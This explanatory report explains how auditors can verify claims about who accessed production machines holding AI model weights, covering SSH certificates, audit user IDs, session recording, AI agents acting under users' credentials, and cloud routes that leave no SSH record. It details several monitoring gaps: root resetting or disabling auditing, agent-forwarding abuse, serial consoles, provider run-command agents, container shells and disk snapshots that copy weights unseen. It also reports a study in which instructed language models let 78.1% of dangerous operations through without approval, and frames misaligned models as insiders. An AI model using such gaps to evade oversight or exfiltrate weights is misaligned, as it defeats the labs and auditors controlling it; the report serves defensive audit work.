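# Auditing privileged access to production machines at AI labs

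## What is privileged production access, and what is an audit of it meant to show?

Companies that build large AI models run them on computers in data centres. The people who maintain those computers install software, restart programs after a crash, replace one version of a model with the next and find faults. This work requires *privileged access*, the power to read any file on a system, change any setting and stop any program. Privileged access matters most in *production*, the live systems that serve users or hold a company's most valuable assets, and less in test systems, where mistakes do little harm. An audit of privileged access examines who had it over some period, who used it and what they did with it.

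An AI lab's main asset is its *model weights*, the numbers learned in training that make up a model. Anyone who copies them can run the model. RAND, an American research institute, called them the "crown jewels of an AI developer's work" in 2024.

### The machine and what runs beneath it

Each server once needed its own physical computer (Chandramouli, Feldman and Witte, 2018). Today one physical computer, the *host*, often runs several *virtual machines* (VMs), which are computers defined in software that share the host's hardware. A program called the *hypervisor* makes this possible. According to *Security Recommendations for Server-based Hypervisor Platforms* (Chandramouli, 2018), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the hypervisor's primary function is to keep the VMs separate while they share the host's resources.

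From the inside, a VM looks much like an ordinary computer, with its own operating system, user accounts and files. An administrator can create, start, pause, stop or snapshot it (save a copy of its state), or move it to another host, without having an account inside it. Chandramouli counts all of these operations among the functions of the hypervisor platform.

When a lab rents its machines from a cloud provider, the provider's staff run the hosts and the hypervisors. The lab's engineers create, change and delete machines from outside them through the provider's interface, called the *control plane*. An inference machine, which runs a trained model to answer users' requests, therefore has at least two sets of administrators. One set has accounts on the machine and the other controls the infrastructure it runs on, though some engineers belong to both.

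A breach of the lower layers (the hardware, the hypervisor or the operating system) is generally more serious than a breach of an application, according to *Security of Interactive and Automated Access Management Using Secure Shell (SSH)* (Ylonen, Turner and colleagues, 2015). Someone who controls the operating system gets everything on the machine, rather than just the one database they would get by breaking into a database account.

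### Logging in, and what an administrator can do

Engineers usually access a running machine through *SSH* (Secure Shell), the standard protocol for logging in to a remote machine and running commands on it. An SSH program on the engineer's laptop contacts a matching program on the server. The two programs agree on how to encrypt the traffic, the server proves its identity with a cryptographic key, and the engineer then proves theirs with a password or a key of their own. The engineer then sees a text prompt, and the commands they type there run on the remote machine.

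What they can do next depends on the account. Unix and Linux systems have an all-powerful administrator account named "root". According to Ylonen and colleagues, an intruder who breaks into it can generally read, change or destroy all data on all accounts, install deeply hidden backdoors, modify the operating system or leave the machine unable to start. An engineer who uses root legitimately has the same powers. NIST's glossary entry *privileged user* defines such a person as someone "authorized (and therefore, trusted)" to perform security functions that ordinary users may not, and auditors worry about that trust. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Privileged user accounts* lists event logs among the things these accounts can modify, so the people under audit may be able to edit the evidence.

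An administrator of an inference machine may be able to copy the model's weights, since the machine needs them to answer requests. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that such a theft is hard to undo because thieves who run the model on their own computers escape the developer's monitoring and safeguards. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in memory, rates inference as a high-risk phase because it spreads across rented hardware and shared data centres, and because the same weights stay in use through millions of requests. An administrator might also alter the served model or its filters, so that users get something other than what the lab tested. Users' questions and the model's answers pass through the machine, so the administrator may be able to read those too. An administrator with root access can also stop the monitoring program that would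 have reported any of this.

### Who holds this access

Infrastructure engineers have privileged production access because they keep the machines running. Researchers may also need it, for example to find out why a new model runs slowly on real traffic. Contractors do some of the same work. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) counts both employees and contractors as possible insider threats. It recommends that labs give regulators approximate headcounts for each tier of access, with separate counts for people who can query a model, those who can retrain it and those who can access its weights.

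Counting the people with access assumes that the lab knows whom it hired. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes North Korean operatives who obtained American IT jobs with stolen identities and AI-generated images. It also cites RAND's advice to reduce the number of people with access to sensitive systems. This is the simplest defence available, because each additional person with access is another whom an attacker could bribe, deceive or impersonate.

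Other holders of privileged access do not work for the lab. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* reports OpenAI's October 2023 statement that it did not distribute the weights of unreleased models outside the company and its technology partner Microsoft. Even this restrictive policy involves two companies, and Microsoft's own administrators would not normally appear on a list of OpenAI's engineers.

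Many holders of privileged access are programs, which log in to machines through *service accounts* (accounts that software uses) to install updates, move files or set up new servers. Ylonen and colleagues observed in 2015 that machines were reconfiguring other machines, "often with very high privileges", and that administrators and vendors had added this access piecemeal, with little planning and no routine for ending it.

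The newest group is AI agents, models that plan and carry out tasks by running commands. Delaney and colleagues note that models in internal use often have access to training infrastructure, weights and security controls. They want developers to report whether a model can execute commands, at what privilege level, and whether it can raise that level itself. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) treats the model itself as an insider, because insider risk comes from authorised access and models now have it.

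This access can make the difference between a manageable insider and a dangerous one. In 2025, Anthropic defined a "sophisticated" insider risk as one from a person who has standing access to systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access. Its security standard at the time did not cover defence against such people, and Delaney and colleagues quote a company report of February 2026 that still excluded it. A lab therefore has reason to rely on records of what these people did as well as on barriers.

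### Three questions about one claim

Suppose a lab publishes a claim that only its twelve approved engineers reached its inference machines in March, and a customer asks an auditor to check it. The auditor could investigate who *could* connect, who *did* connect, or what they did once connected. Each question requires a different kind of evidence.

Permission lists show who could use privileged access. They include the accounts on each machine, the keys it accepts and the roles that people hold in the control plane. In periodic *access reviews*, labs check who holds which permissions and whether they still need them. These lists can't confirm a lab's claim that only twelve people used their access in March. The claim may be true even if the lists contain forty names, because twenty-eight of those people may not have used their access that month. It may also be false when the lists contain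 exactly twelve names, since a thirteenth person could have received permission on 9 March, used it, and lost it on 10 March, between two reviews. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) makes the same point about AI agents, noting that a configuration can show what an agent could do, but only a record of the run shows what it did.

To find out who did connect, the auditor examines connection logs, a form of *audit log*. An audit log is a time-ordered record of security-relevant events that a company keeps so that someone can examine them later. Control AU-3 in NIST's catalogue, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), sets out what an entry should contain. As worded on Tarleton State University's *AU-3* page, an entry must establish the type of event, when and where it happened, its source, its outcome and the identity of whoever or whatever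 was involved. A good entry might record that a certain engineer's account successfully logged in to a certain machine from a certain network address at 14:02 on 9 March.

Such an entry would look the same whether the engineer restarted a stalled program or copied the weights. Telling the two apart requires session records, which capture the content of a session, and a lab can have excellent connection logs without having any session records. *AU-14 Session Audit*, another control from the NIST catalogue, lists keystrokes and file transfers among the things to capture, describes the capability as an addition to event logging, and tells organisations to consult lawyers before they use it.

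The fictional lab's sentence covers only who connected, so it would still be true if one of the twelve had stolen the weights on 9 March.

### Occurrence, completeness and integrity

Suppose the lab hands over a connection log for March, and every entry names one of the twelve. Whether that settles the matter depends on three properties of the log, the first two of which are long-standing terms in financial auditing. *Occurrence* means that the recorded events happened. *Completeness* means that the log includes every event that belongs in it. *Integrity* means that nobody has altered or removed entries since the system wrote them.

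The first two require tests in opposite directions. ACCA, a professional body for accountants, uses sales as an example. To test occurrence, the auditor picks entries from the sales ledger and traces each one back to an invoice, a dispatch note and a customer's order, which can reveal invented sales. To test completeness, the auditor starts with customers' orders and looks for each one in the ledger, which can reveal sales that nobody recorded.

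Suppose people and programs connected to the inference machines 500 times in March, and the fictional log has 497 entries, all genuine. The auditor draws fifty entries and matches each to a record of the engineer's laptop opening the connection, so the log appears sound on occurrence. Checking all 497 entries would still not reveal the three missing connections, because every item tested comes from the log. To find them, the auditor has to start from another source, such as the records of a network gateway that the traffic passed through, and look for each connection in the log.

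Integrity is separate from completeness. If the three connections never produced an entry, the log is incomplete, but nobody has tampered with it and a cryptographic check will pass. Zhao constructs a case in which an AI agent's signed log contains three emails but the mail gateway shows four from the agent's account. The signatures verify, but they don't show that the fourth email is missing. A log can also be complete when the system writes it and lose its integrity a week later if an administrator replaces one name with another. The log still has the correct number of entries. If the administrator deletes the entry instead, the log loses both integrity and completeness.

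The hard part of verifying that only approved people used privileged access is showing that the access log is complete. If an unapproved person gets in without leaving an entry, the log understates access. *AS 1105*, the audit evidence standard of the PCAOB, which regulates company auditors in the US, says that a test's relevance depends partly on whether it is designed to detect understatement or overstatement. It also treats evidence from a knowledgeable independent source as more reliable than evidence that comes only from inside the company. When auditors use information the company produced, they must test its accuracy and completeness, or test the controls over them. These rules govern audits of accounts, and nobody has to apply them to server logs, but the same reasons for caution apply to a log that a lab exports from its own machines, because it is also information the company produced.

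### What the lab's sentence leaves undefined

An auditor can't start on the lab's sentence as it stands, because someone must first decide what nearly every word in it means. Zhao calls a claim about an AI agent auditable when it specifies a policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and a rule for deciding the result. These requirements fit claims about human access equally well, and the lab's sentence meets almost none of them.

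| Words in the claim | What they leave open |
|---|---|
| "only" | Whether the lab checked every way into the machines or just the SSH log |
| "the twelve approved" | Who approved them, under which version of which policy, and whether the list changed during the month |
| "engineers" | Whether service accounts, AI agents and the cloud provider's staff count, and whether twelve means people or accounts |
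| "reached" | Whether a failed login counts, or a snapshot that someone took through the control plane without logging in |
| "our inference machines" | Whether the claim covers VMs that existed for an hour, test machines with the same weights, and the hosts underneath |
| "in March" | Which time zone applies, and what to do with a session that began on 28 February and was still open the next day |

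A lab that worked through the table might make a claim like this: "From 00:00 UTC on 1 March to 00:00 UTC on 1 April 2026, every successful SSH login to a virtual machine holding production weights came from the personal account of an engineer on version 3 of the approved list, except for logins by the deployment service account." To check it, an auditor can ask for the SSH logs that the machines write, a control plane inventory of every VM that existed in the period, the approved list and its change history from whoever maintains it, and the gateway's own record of connections. The lab and the auditor would also have to agree in advance on what would confirm or refute the claim.

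The new sentence is easier to test because it claims less. Zhao's example narrows in the same way. A firm first claims that "a person approves every external email" and ends up claiming this only for emails with attachments, in one month, under one version of one policy, where a single approval may cover a whole batch. The fictional lab's new sentence leaves out snapshots, the cloud provider's administrators and everything the deployment account did. A customer who read the original sentence in March would probably have assumed it covered all three.

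## What does an SSH login record prove about who connected?

The lab's narrower claim is that every successful SSH login to a machine with production weights came from an approved engineer's personal account, except for logins by the deployment service account. An auditor tests this by reading login entries. A genuine entry identifies the credential that opened the session. Linking that credential to a person requires several more records, and there is usually no record of the last step.

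### One login, step by step

One of the twelve is a fictional engineer named Hanna Weber, whose account is `hweber`. Just before two o'clock on 9 March, she signs in to the lab's *identity provider*, the central service that checks who staff are before other systems let them in. A program on her laptop then generates a new pair of cryptographic keys, keeps the private key on the laptop, and sends the public key to the lab's *certificate authority* (CA), a service that signs statements tying a key to a name. The CA confirms that Hanna has signed in and returns an *SSH certificate* that is valid for eight hours.

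According to *SSH Certificate Format* (Miller, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards, an SSH certificate contains a public key, a serial number, a readable identifier meant for logs, the names the holder may log in under, a start and end time, and the signature of the certificate authority (CA). The format originated in OpenSSH, which has supported it since 2010.

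At 14:02 Hanna types the command to connect to a machine called `infer-07`. Her connection passes through a gateway between staff laptops and production. Her laptop sends the server the certificate and a signature it has just made with the private key. Miller's draft requires the server to verify the CA's signature and check that the certificate is still within its dates and lists a name the server accepts for this account. The server doesn't need a copy of Hanna's public key beforehand, because it trusts what the CA has signed.

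Many organisations don't use a CA. At one of these, Hanna would keep a single long-lived, or *static*, key pair, and an administrator would add her public key to the `authorized_keys` file on every server she uses.

Each system on the route writes its own entry. These are invented and shortened:

```
13:58:07 idp       sign-in ok user=hweber method=passkey device=laptop-0417
13:58:09 ca        issued serial=88213 id=hweber@lab.example
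                   key=SHA256:Qm7x valid=13:58-21:58
14:02:10 gateway   user=hweber from=198.51.100.23 to=infer-07
14:02:11 infer-07  sshd: Accepted publickey for hweber from 10.0.3.7
                   port 51820 ssh2: ED25519-CERT SHA256:Qm7x
                   ID hweber@lab.example (serial 88213)
                   CA ED25519 SHA256:T4vk
14:02:11 infer-07  kernel: login auid=1007 ses=412
```

The strings that begin with `SHA256` are *fingerprints*, short codes computed from public keys. The address in the server's entry, 10.0.3.7, belongs to the gateway, because the connection reached the server through the gateway. To find the address Hanna connected from, the auditor has to match the server's entry to the gateway's by account, time and destination.

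### From a fingerprint to a person

If the server's entry is genuine and the cryptography is sound, the entry by itself proves only that whoever connected at 14:02:11 could sign with the private key that matches `Qm7x`.

| Step | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| From the fingerprint to a certificate | The same fingerprint and serial number in the CA's issuing log | The CA signed only genuine requests, and nobody else has its signing key |
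| From the certificate to an account holder | The sign-in two seconds before the CA issued it, and the staff directory | Only Hanna can sign in as `hweber` |
| From the key to a device | The device name in the sign-in entry | The private key never left the laptop |
| From the device to a person | None of these logs | Hanna was using the laptop, and nobody and nothing else on it used the key |

The first assumption matters most to the lab as a whole. Miller warns that an attacker who steals the CA's key, or persuades the CA to sign an improper request, can create certificates that every machine trusting that CA will accept. A forger with the CA's key could copy Hanna's name and serial number 88213 into a new certificate. But without her private key, the forger would have to use a different key pair, and its fingerprint would not match the one in the issuing log. OpenSSH used to log a certificate's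 identifier and the CA's fingerprint but not the fingerprint of the user's own key, as djm (2018) explains in *upstream*. A small change added that fingerprint, so auditors can now make this comparison.

The second assumption fails if someone persuades the lab's help desk to reset Hanna's sign-in. That person would get a valid certificate in her name, and all five entries would be consistent.

A network address does little to support the third, since many devices on a network can share one address. A certificate can list permitted source addresses, and servers must refuse it from any other address. If the lab lists only its gateway, a thief with Hanna's key and certificate still has to connect through the gateway, which creates another log entry and may refuse the connection.

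Because of the fourth assumption, the record proves only that someone or something used Hanna's credential. A colleague at her unlocked laptop would produce the same server entry as Hanna, and so would malicious software running under her account. Hartman, in *Securing SSH Keys in Cloud Environments*, describes how an intruder could use her credential without touching the laptop. Many engineers run an *SSH agent* (unrelated to AI agents), a program that holds unlocked private keys in memory and signs login requests on demand. A setting called agent forwarding lets a remote machine send requests to it. An intruder on the gateway could use Hanna's forwarded agent to log in to other machines as her, without copying her key. Hartman recommends turning forwarding off and using an option called ProxyJump, which carries a connection through the gateway without exposing the agent.

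An auditor can use other evidence to judge how likely it is that Hanna was at the keyboard. Door records might show that she was in the office at 14:02, a maintenance ticket might explain why she needed `infer-07`, and the auditor can ask her. The lab's narrower claim doesn't require knowing who was at the keyboard, because it mentions only the accounts that logins came from. The original sentence, "only the twelve approved engineers reached our inference machines in March", is about people, so it depends on all four assumptions.

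### Passwords, keys, certificates and hardware

Password logins give the auditor the least evidence of who connected. According to its source code, OpenSSH adds key details to a login entry only when the user presented a key, so the entry for a password login has an account, an address and a port. If two people know the password, their entries look the same.

When someone logs in with a static key, OpenSSH records the key's fingerprint. According to *which ssh publickey was used to access an account* (2017), it has done so since version 6.3, released in 2013, so an administrator can tell which of several keys opened an account. But the fingerprint doesn't contain a name, so the lab has to maintain a list of who owns each key. The list is less useful when people reuse keys, and Hartman, who writes about forensic investigations, reports that automation accounts often share private keys across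 environments. Static keys also don't expire, so someone who copied Hanna's key in 2023 could log in with it in 2026, and the log would show her key's fingerprint.

Certificates add a name and a serial number to the login entry and tie it to the time the CA issued the certificate. If the lab has chosen short lifetimes, a thief has only a few hours to use a stolen certificate. But the format allows certificates with no end date, and the annotated example in Miller's draft is valid from 2011 to 2039. A certificate like that is hardly better than a static key. Even a short lifetime limits only new logins, because the server checks the dates when a session opens. Hanna's session could still be running after her certificate expires at 21:58.

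Refused certificates can be harder to attribute than accepted ones. *LogLevel INFO shows few details for Certificate invalid*, a message from Lars to an OpenSSH mailing list, shows that when a certificate lacks the right name, version 9.9 at its default log setting writes an error that includes neither the account nor the certificate. A lab that wants to make claims about attempted access would need more detailed logging.

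Hardware-backed keys address the copying problem because the private key stays inside a security token or chip, which makes signatures without releasing it. Some tokens can also certify in the signature that someone touched them or passed a PIN or fingerprint check. Miller describes servers that refuse signatures from such keys without proof of touch, unless the certificate exempts the user, and an option to require the PIN or fingerprint check. Some SSH programs support these token types, but no formal SSH standard covers them yet.

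With compulsory touch, malicious software on Hanna's laptop can't log in unless someone touches the token. It can still wait until she expects to log in and get her to approve the wrong connection, or type commands into a session she has already opened. A touch shows that somebody was there, and a PIN narrows that down to people who know it. A certificate that lasts a few hours, on a hardware-backed key with compulsory verification, is the strongest of these options for attribution, but Hanna can still lend a colleague her token and PIN.

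### Shared accounts and changes of user

If several engineers log in directly as root, each with their own key, the fingerprints show which key opened each session, but what happens afterwards is logged as "root". Hartman calls direct root login one of the most common misconfigurations found in forensic reviews, and says that the missing link to an individual weakens the evidence in audits and lawsuits. The usual advice is to block direct root logins and have engineers use personal accounts with `sudo`, a program that runs a command with root's powers and logs who asked for it.

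This creates another difficulty. Once Hanna has switched to root, the operating system treats her programs as root's. Linux handles this with a second identifier, the *audit user ID* or `auid`. The login process sets it once, and every program that starts in the session inherits it. Red Hat's *Auditing the system*, a manual for a widely used version of Linux, explains that it stays the same when a user switches accounts. Suppose Hanna copies the model weights as root nine minutes after logging in. With a suitable rule in place, the kernel (the core of the operating system) would write something like this:

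```
14:11:40 infer-07  audit: syscall=openat success=yes auid=1007 uid=0
                   ses=412 exe="/usr/bin/cp"
                   name="/models/prod/weights.bin" key="weights"
```

The program ran as root (user 0), but the `auid` is still Hanna's 1007, and session number 412 links the program to her login at 14:02.

The identifier depends on correct configuration of the module that sets it. The module's manual page, Linux-PAM's *pam_loginuid(8)*, says to use it only for programs through which people enter the machine, such as the SSH server. If an administrator also attaches it to `sudo`, it overwrites Hanna's number with root's. An Ubuntu bug report, Launchpad's *PAM misconfiguration for auditd results in audit trail loss*, describes this mistake in a configuration where the module was in a shared settings file.

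Users can also get round it on a correctly configured machine. Hartman describes intruders who find a readable private key for root and run `ssh root@localhost`, which logs in to the machine from itself. Because this is a new login, the session gets root's `auid` of 0 and `sudo` logs nothing. Background services have no `auid`, according to Tenable's *DISA STIG Red Hat Enterprise Linux 10 v1r1*, a security configuration guide. If Hanna uses her root powers to have the system start a program as a service, log entries for the program's actions won't carry her `auid`. Ready-made rules can make this worse. One of Red Hat's examples logs deleted and renamed files only where the `auid` is 1000 or higher and excludes cases where it is unset, so it would miss deletions and renames by both the intruder who logged in as root and Hanna's service.

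Kernel developers argued in 2013 about how much the `auid` is worth as evidence. Steve Grubb, who wrote the module, favoured a setting that prevents changes to it after login, because a lawyer could then argue in court that an action belonged to a particular account. Paris (2013), in *audit*, replied that calling this tamper-proof was "a lie" when the user has the privilege that controls auditing, since that user can turn auditing off. The setting still exists. The Linux kernel's *Audit Login UID* documentation states that, without it, a process with that privilege can rewrite the `auid`. Root normally has the privilege. The `auid` is therefore good evidence about engineers who use `sudo` in the ordinary way, but much weaker evidence about one who is trying to hide.

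### Records of what happened after login

A lab needs more detailed records than a connection log to find out what an engineer did after connecting. These records vary in what they capture and the resources they require.

| Record | What it captures | What it misses | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection log | Account, credential, time and source address | Everything after login | Very little: a few lines per login |
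| Command log | The commands a user entered | What a script did once it started | Secrets that people type as part of a command |
| Kernel event log | Selected operations, such as opening or deleting a file | File contents, and any operation without a rule | Extra work for the machine, and several records per event |
| Session recording | Text on the screen, and optionally keystrokes | The work of programs that print nothing | Large volume, loss of privacy, and passwords if it includes keystrokes |

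Connection logs are small enough to keep for every machine. Philippe, a user of the Linux audit mailing list, posted a real example in which one login produced about five lines, from the accepted key to the start of the shell (the program that reads commands).

Command logs also record what the user typed. Amazon Web Services' *Streaming session data using Amazon CloudWatch Logs (console)* describes a gateway service that can send these logs off the machine during the session, along with the user's ID. The logs are compact because they can omit output. Proofpoint's commercial monitoring product records only commands by default, partly so that displaying a huge file doesn't overload the server, according to its *Data Recording Policy*. But if Hanna runs `./fix.sh`, a list of typed commands contains only the script's name.

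The kernel's event log records more detail than the commands a user ran, and can show which files the script opened. In Red Hat's example, a user's failed attempt to display one protected file produces four linked records, covering the operation, the working directory, the file and the full command line. A busy machine can therefore generate a large number of records, and the kernel also has to check every system call (a program's request to the operating system) against its rules.

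A narrow audit rule covering only the weights files could be very useful on an inference machine. The inference program opens those files too, but it normally runs as a background service and so has no `auid`. A record with Hanna's `auid` would therefore stand out. It would show that she opened the file with a copying program, but not where the data went.

Full session recordings are the easiest records to understand, because an auditor can replay them. Red Hat's *Configuring session recording by using the CLI* describes a program that sits between the user's terminal and the shell and copies what passes between them. Keystroke recording is off by default because it captures every password in plain text, as Red Hat's *Getting started with Session Recording on RHEL* warns. Recording screen output can also expose private data. If Hanna debugs a fault by looking at live requests, the recording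 will contain users' private questions, and the lab will have a second copy of them to protect and a new group of people who can read it.

Red Hat describes the recording as "unchangeable", but says on the same page that root can disable or bypass it, which makes recordings of root unreliable for audits. Recording at the gateway instead puts the recording out of reach of root on the inference machine. However, AWS's *Enabling and disabling session logging* (2025) explains that its gateway can't log the content of SSH sessions, because SSH encrypts them end to end and the gateway only carries the encrypted traffic. To record at the gateway, a lab has to end the encrypted connection there and open a second one to the server, or replace SSH with a protocol that the gateway can read.

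### AI agents that log in as their users

Suppose Hanna had instead asked an AI agent on her laptop to find out why `infer-07` was slow, and the agent had connected with her certificate and run all the commands itself. The server's login entry would be the same, and the `auid` would still be 1007. A session recording would show the agent's commands as if they were hers. The agent's own log might show that it ran them, but that log would be on her laptop, outside the lab's production records.

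*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the opposite failure, in which investigators know which agent acted but can't trace it to an accountable person, for instance because several people share its service account. The remedy for both failures is to give each agent its own persistent ID and a named owner, and never to run it on shared credentials or those of the person it works for. *SARC* (2026), a governance framework for AI agents, gives the reason: "An agent acting on behalf of a user is not the user". It asks that every log entry record who requested an action, which agent planned it, which agent carried it out and under whose authority.

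For web services, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to identify both the agent and the user. It builds on OAuth, a standard that lets a user grant a program limited access without giving it a password. The program presents a token, a signed pass in which one field identifies the agent and another the user. Every agent has exactly one identifier and credentials that expire at a set time. The paper's co-authors work at companies including AWS, OpenAI and Okta, and an IETF working group has since adopted the draft.

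SSH doesn't use these tokens, but a lab could get a similar result with certificates. The certificate format would allow the lab's CA to issue the agent a certificate with the identifier `agent-31 for hweber`, valid for ten minutes and restricted to one diagnostic command. The server's entry would then contain both names, showing that the CA had linked the agent to Hanna. The auditor would still need a record of what she had approved.

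Labs may not do this partly because the person who creates an agent usually isn't allowed to issue credentials for the services it will use, as Carleton (2026) observes in *Workload Authorization Grant*, an exploratory draft by an Anthropic engineer that doesn't represent the company's position. Agents then share one credential, and nobody can tell which of them did what. Carleton proposes that the platform hosting the agents vouch for each one under an identifier that it never changes or reassigns. The proposal covers only agents that act on their own behalf, so it would help with an automated maintenance agent but not with the one on Hanna's laptop. Some researchers would go further and keep credentials away from agents altogether. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) surveys designs in which an intermediary holds the credentials and makes requests for the agent, which also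 gives the auditor a record that the agent didn't write.

A stable identifier can hide a change in the agent. `agent-31` might run on one model on 9 March and another by 20 March. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore recommends that companies verify an agent's credentials again when its underlying model changes. It also recommends a clear policy on agents that keep working after the user's session ends.

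Recording the human's approval is difficult. Zhao compares two emails from a fictional agent. For the first, a separate authorisation server logged the user's approval of that recipient and that attachment four seconds before the mail gateway logged the delivery. For the second, the agent's chat window logged that the user had clicked to confirm, but the authorisation server had no record of an approval. The chat log shows only that the interface registered a confirmation under the user's account, and even the authorisation server's record can't show what the user understood. For Hanna's agent, a useful approval would specify the machine and the command, because an entry that read "Hanna approved SSH access" would cover both restarting a program and copying the weights.

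Approvals also need protection against reuse. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) tested a system that ties each approval to the exact bytes the agent is about to run. An early version blocked 77.8% of attempts to reuse an approval, and making each approval valid only once raised that to 100%. Jing also instructed three language models to require approval before dangerous operations, and they let 78.1% of those operations through. Telling an agent to require approval is therefore poor evidence that a person approved what it ran.

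Sources disagree about how much of this is solved. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* says that mature standards already provide the technology to connect agents with accountable people. *Auditable Agents* (2026) acknowledges progress on who may act, but says that tracing who caused an outcome when agents delegate to one another is largely an open problem. These positions are compatible if the first is about issuing identities and the second about reconstructing events. Hanna's agent might pass the job to a second agent, which chooses a third-party tool, which opens the connection. Each could have a valid identity, but the server's log would show only the tool's. An IETF draft on audit architecture likewise says that existing logs often capture isolated events without consistently showing who delegated what to whom.

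*Auditable Agents* proposes two measures of the problem. *Attribution completeness* is the fraction of actions for which an auditor can recover the whole chain from the user to the final service, and *attribution chain depth* is the average length of the chain recovered. Suppose the lab's agents took 40 actions on inference machines in March. An auditor can trace 30 of them through all three links back to an engineer, but can recover only the last link for the other 10. Completeness is 30/40, or 75%, and average depth is (30 × 3 + 10 × 1)/40, or 2.5 links. Both measures cover only actions the lab knows about, so an agent that reached a machine without leaving any record would not lower either.

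## Which routes into a virtual machine leave no SSH record?

The SSH server on `infer-07` logs only the logins made through it. Cloud providers offer several other ways to run commands on a machine or copy its disk, mostly so that customers can repair machines when SSH isn't working. Each of these has its own log, default settings and owner. A lab with a complete SSH log may therefore still not know everyone who accessed its machines.

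Suppose the fictional lab employs a platform engineer named Jonas Reid, who isn't one of the twelve and has no account on `infer-07`. He creates and repairs machines through the control plane, and his role there lets him use most of the routes below.

### The serial console

Administrators once repaired servers by plugging a text terminal into the serial port, and cloud providers imitate this in software. AWS's *EC2 Serial Console for instances* compares its console to a keyboard and monitor attached to the machine. The console works even when the machine has no network connection. According to AWS's *Configure access to the EC2 Serial Console*, the connection runs outside the customer's virtual network, so the firewall rules there don't apply. The connection also bypasses the lab's SSH gateway.

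On Google Cloud, a user can connect to a VM's serial console with an SSH client and an SSH key without leaving an SSH entry on the VM. Google Cloud's *Troubleshooting using the serial console* describes regional gateways that check the key and pass text to the VM's serial port, so the connection bypasses the VM's own SSH server.

Google records the start and end of each session in the customer's audit logs, with the caller's network address, a username and the duration. It also records failed attempts. The username is just the one given in the request, and Google uses it to select the public key to check. Interactive access is off by default, but a setting on one machine overrides the setting for the whole project. An auditor who checks only the project setting could miss a machine where someone has turned interactive access on.

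AWS also leaves the console off by default. A customer has to allow it in each region and then give individual users permission. To start a session, a user sends a public key through the control plane, and CloudTrail, AWS's log of control plane requests, records that request.

Microsoft's cloud, Azure, has the opposite default. Microsoft's *Azure Serial Console for Linux* says that the console is on for every customer until someone disables it. Users need a sufficiently powerful control plane role and a password account on the machine, but they can create the account from the Azure portal, so this route is open even on a machine that accepts only SSH keys. Azure logs console access and the text on the screen in the machine's boot diagnostics, which are on by default for machines created in the portal. However, new entries eventually overwrite old ones, and the VM's administrator controls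 access to the log.

If a second user connects to Azure's console while a colleague is logged in, Azure disconnects the colleague without logging them out and puts the second user into the same session. The second user's commands could then appear under the colleague's account. Microsoft suggests a ten-minute timeout on Linux, which reduces the risk.

The VM's operating system keeps its own record of console use. Microsoft's *Azure Serial Console Attack and Defense Part 2* (2023) includes searches for failed console logins and `sudo` commands in the machine's general system log, where the label `ttyS0` identifies the serial port. A request for "all SSH entries" would miss these, so auditors should request all login entries instead.

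### Commands through the provider's agent

Cloud providers also supply a background program, again called an agent, that runs inside the VM and carries out instructions from the control plane. AWS's agent runs as root. *Restricting access to root-level commands through SSM Agent*, from AWS, explains that anyone allowed to send it commands therefore has root powers too, and advises customers to limit who may send commands and to which machines. Azure's equivalent, Run Command, also runs scripts with elevated privileges, and Microsoft recommends it for machines with no open SSH port. Jonas could restart the inference program this way without an account on the machine.

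The main record is in the control plane log, which belongs to the lab's cloud account and shows which identity sent a command to which machine. On AWS, this log is CloudTrail, which is active from the day a customer opens an account. Microsoft's *AZT301.1*, a catalogue entry on this technique, lists the Azure activity log as the place to find Run Command requests.

Sources differ on whether the logs also show the command itself. AWS's *Running commands on managed nodes* warns against putting passwords in commands, because anyone who can read the stored CloudTrail logs can see them in plain text. SANS, a security training organisation, reports that both AWS and Azure remove command text from their main audit logs. Elastic's *Azure VM Managed Run Command Created or Updated with Unusual Principal* says the same about Azure and tells investigators to retrieve the script from the VM. A lab can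 check its own configuration by sending a harmless command and reading the resulting log entry.

Other copies of the command are easier to lose or alter. AWS keeps a command history for up to 30 days. Azure leaves the script in a file on the machine, where anyone with root access can change it. Azure also returns only the last 4,096 bytes of output.

Commands from the agent are also harder to connect to a person in the kernel's event log. Because the agent is a background service, an entry showing that Jonas's script opened the weights file would normally have no audit user ID. Elastic suggests looking for programs that the Azure agent started within about two minutes of the control plane entry, which links the program to Jonas by timing.

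The AWS agent can also open an interactive session. According to AWS, the lab's session preferences determine whether the lab gets a record of the commands and their output.

### Shells inside containers

A lab may run its inference program in a *container*, which packages a program with the files it needs and isolates it from other programs on the same machine. Kubernetes is a widely used system for managing containers across a group of machines, called a *cluster*. An engineer can open a shell inside a running container through the Kubernetes API server, which handles requests to the cluster, without logging in over SSH. The shell can usually read the same files as the inference program, including the weights.

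The API server can record the request, but it logs nothing unless an administrator supplies a policy file, according to Kubernetes' *Auditing*. The policy's rules assign each request one of four levels of detail, from no entry to the full request and response. Even the highest level doesn't include the commands the engineer types in the shell. GoLinuxCloud's *Kubernetes Audit Logging with Policy Examples* explains that the log captures only the request to open the shell and its initial options.

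Customers who rent a managed cluster get the provider's defaults. On AWS, the audit log is off until the customer turns it on for each cluster, according to AWS's *Send control plane logs to CloudWatch Logs*. AWS's *CloudWatch logging* gives the cost of ingesting and storing the data as the reason. Google supplies its own policy, which generally sends requests to create, change or delete something to one log and read requests to a second log that depends on the customer's configuration, according to Google Cloud's *Audit policy*. An auditor can open a test shell to find out where the entry appears.

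An audit log can lose events even when it is turned on. AWS describes its log delivery as "best effort". When Kubernetes sends events to a remote service, by default it buffers up to 10,000 and drops events if the buffer overflows. It also counts events lost to export errors, and an auditor can request that count for March. Administrators can instead choose a strict mode, in which a request fails if the server can't log its arrival. This helps keep the log complete, but a logging fault can then stop engineers from managing the cluster.

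### Disk snapshots

Jonas can copy the disk of `infer-07` without logging in to the machine. He requests a snapshot from the control plane, and anyone with permission to read the snapshot can read the files on it, including the weights if they are on that disk. The operating system of `infer-07` has no record of the copy.

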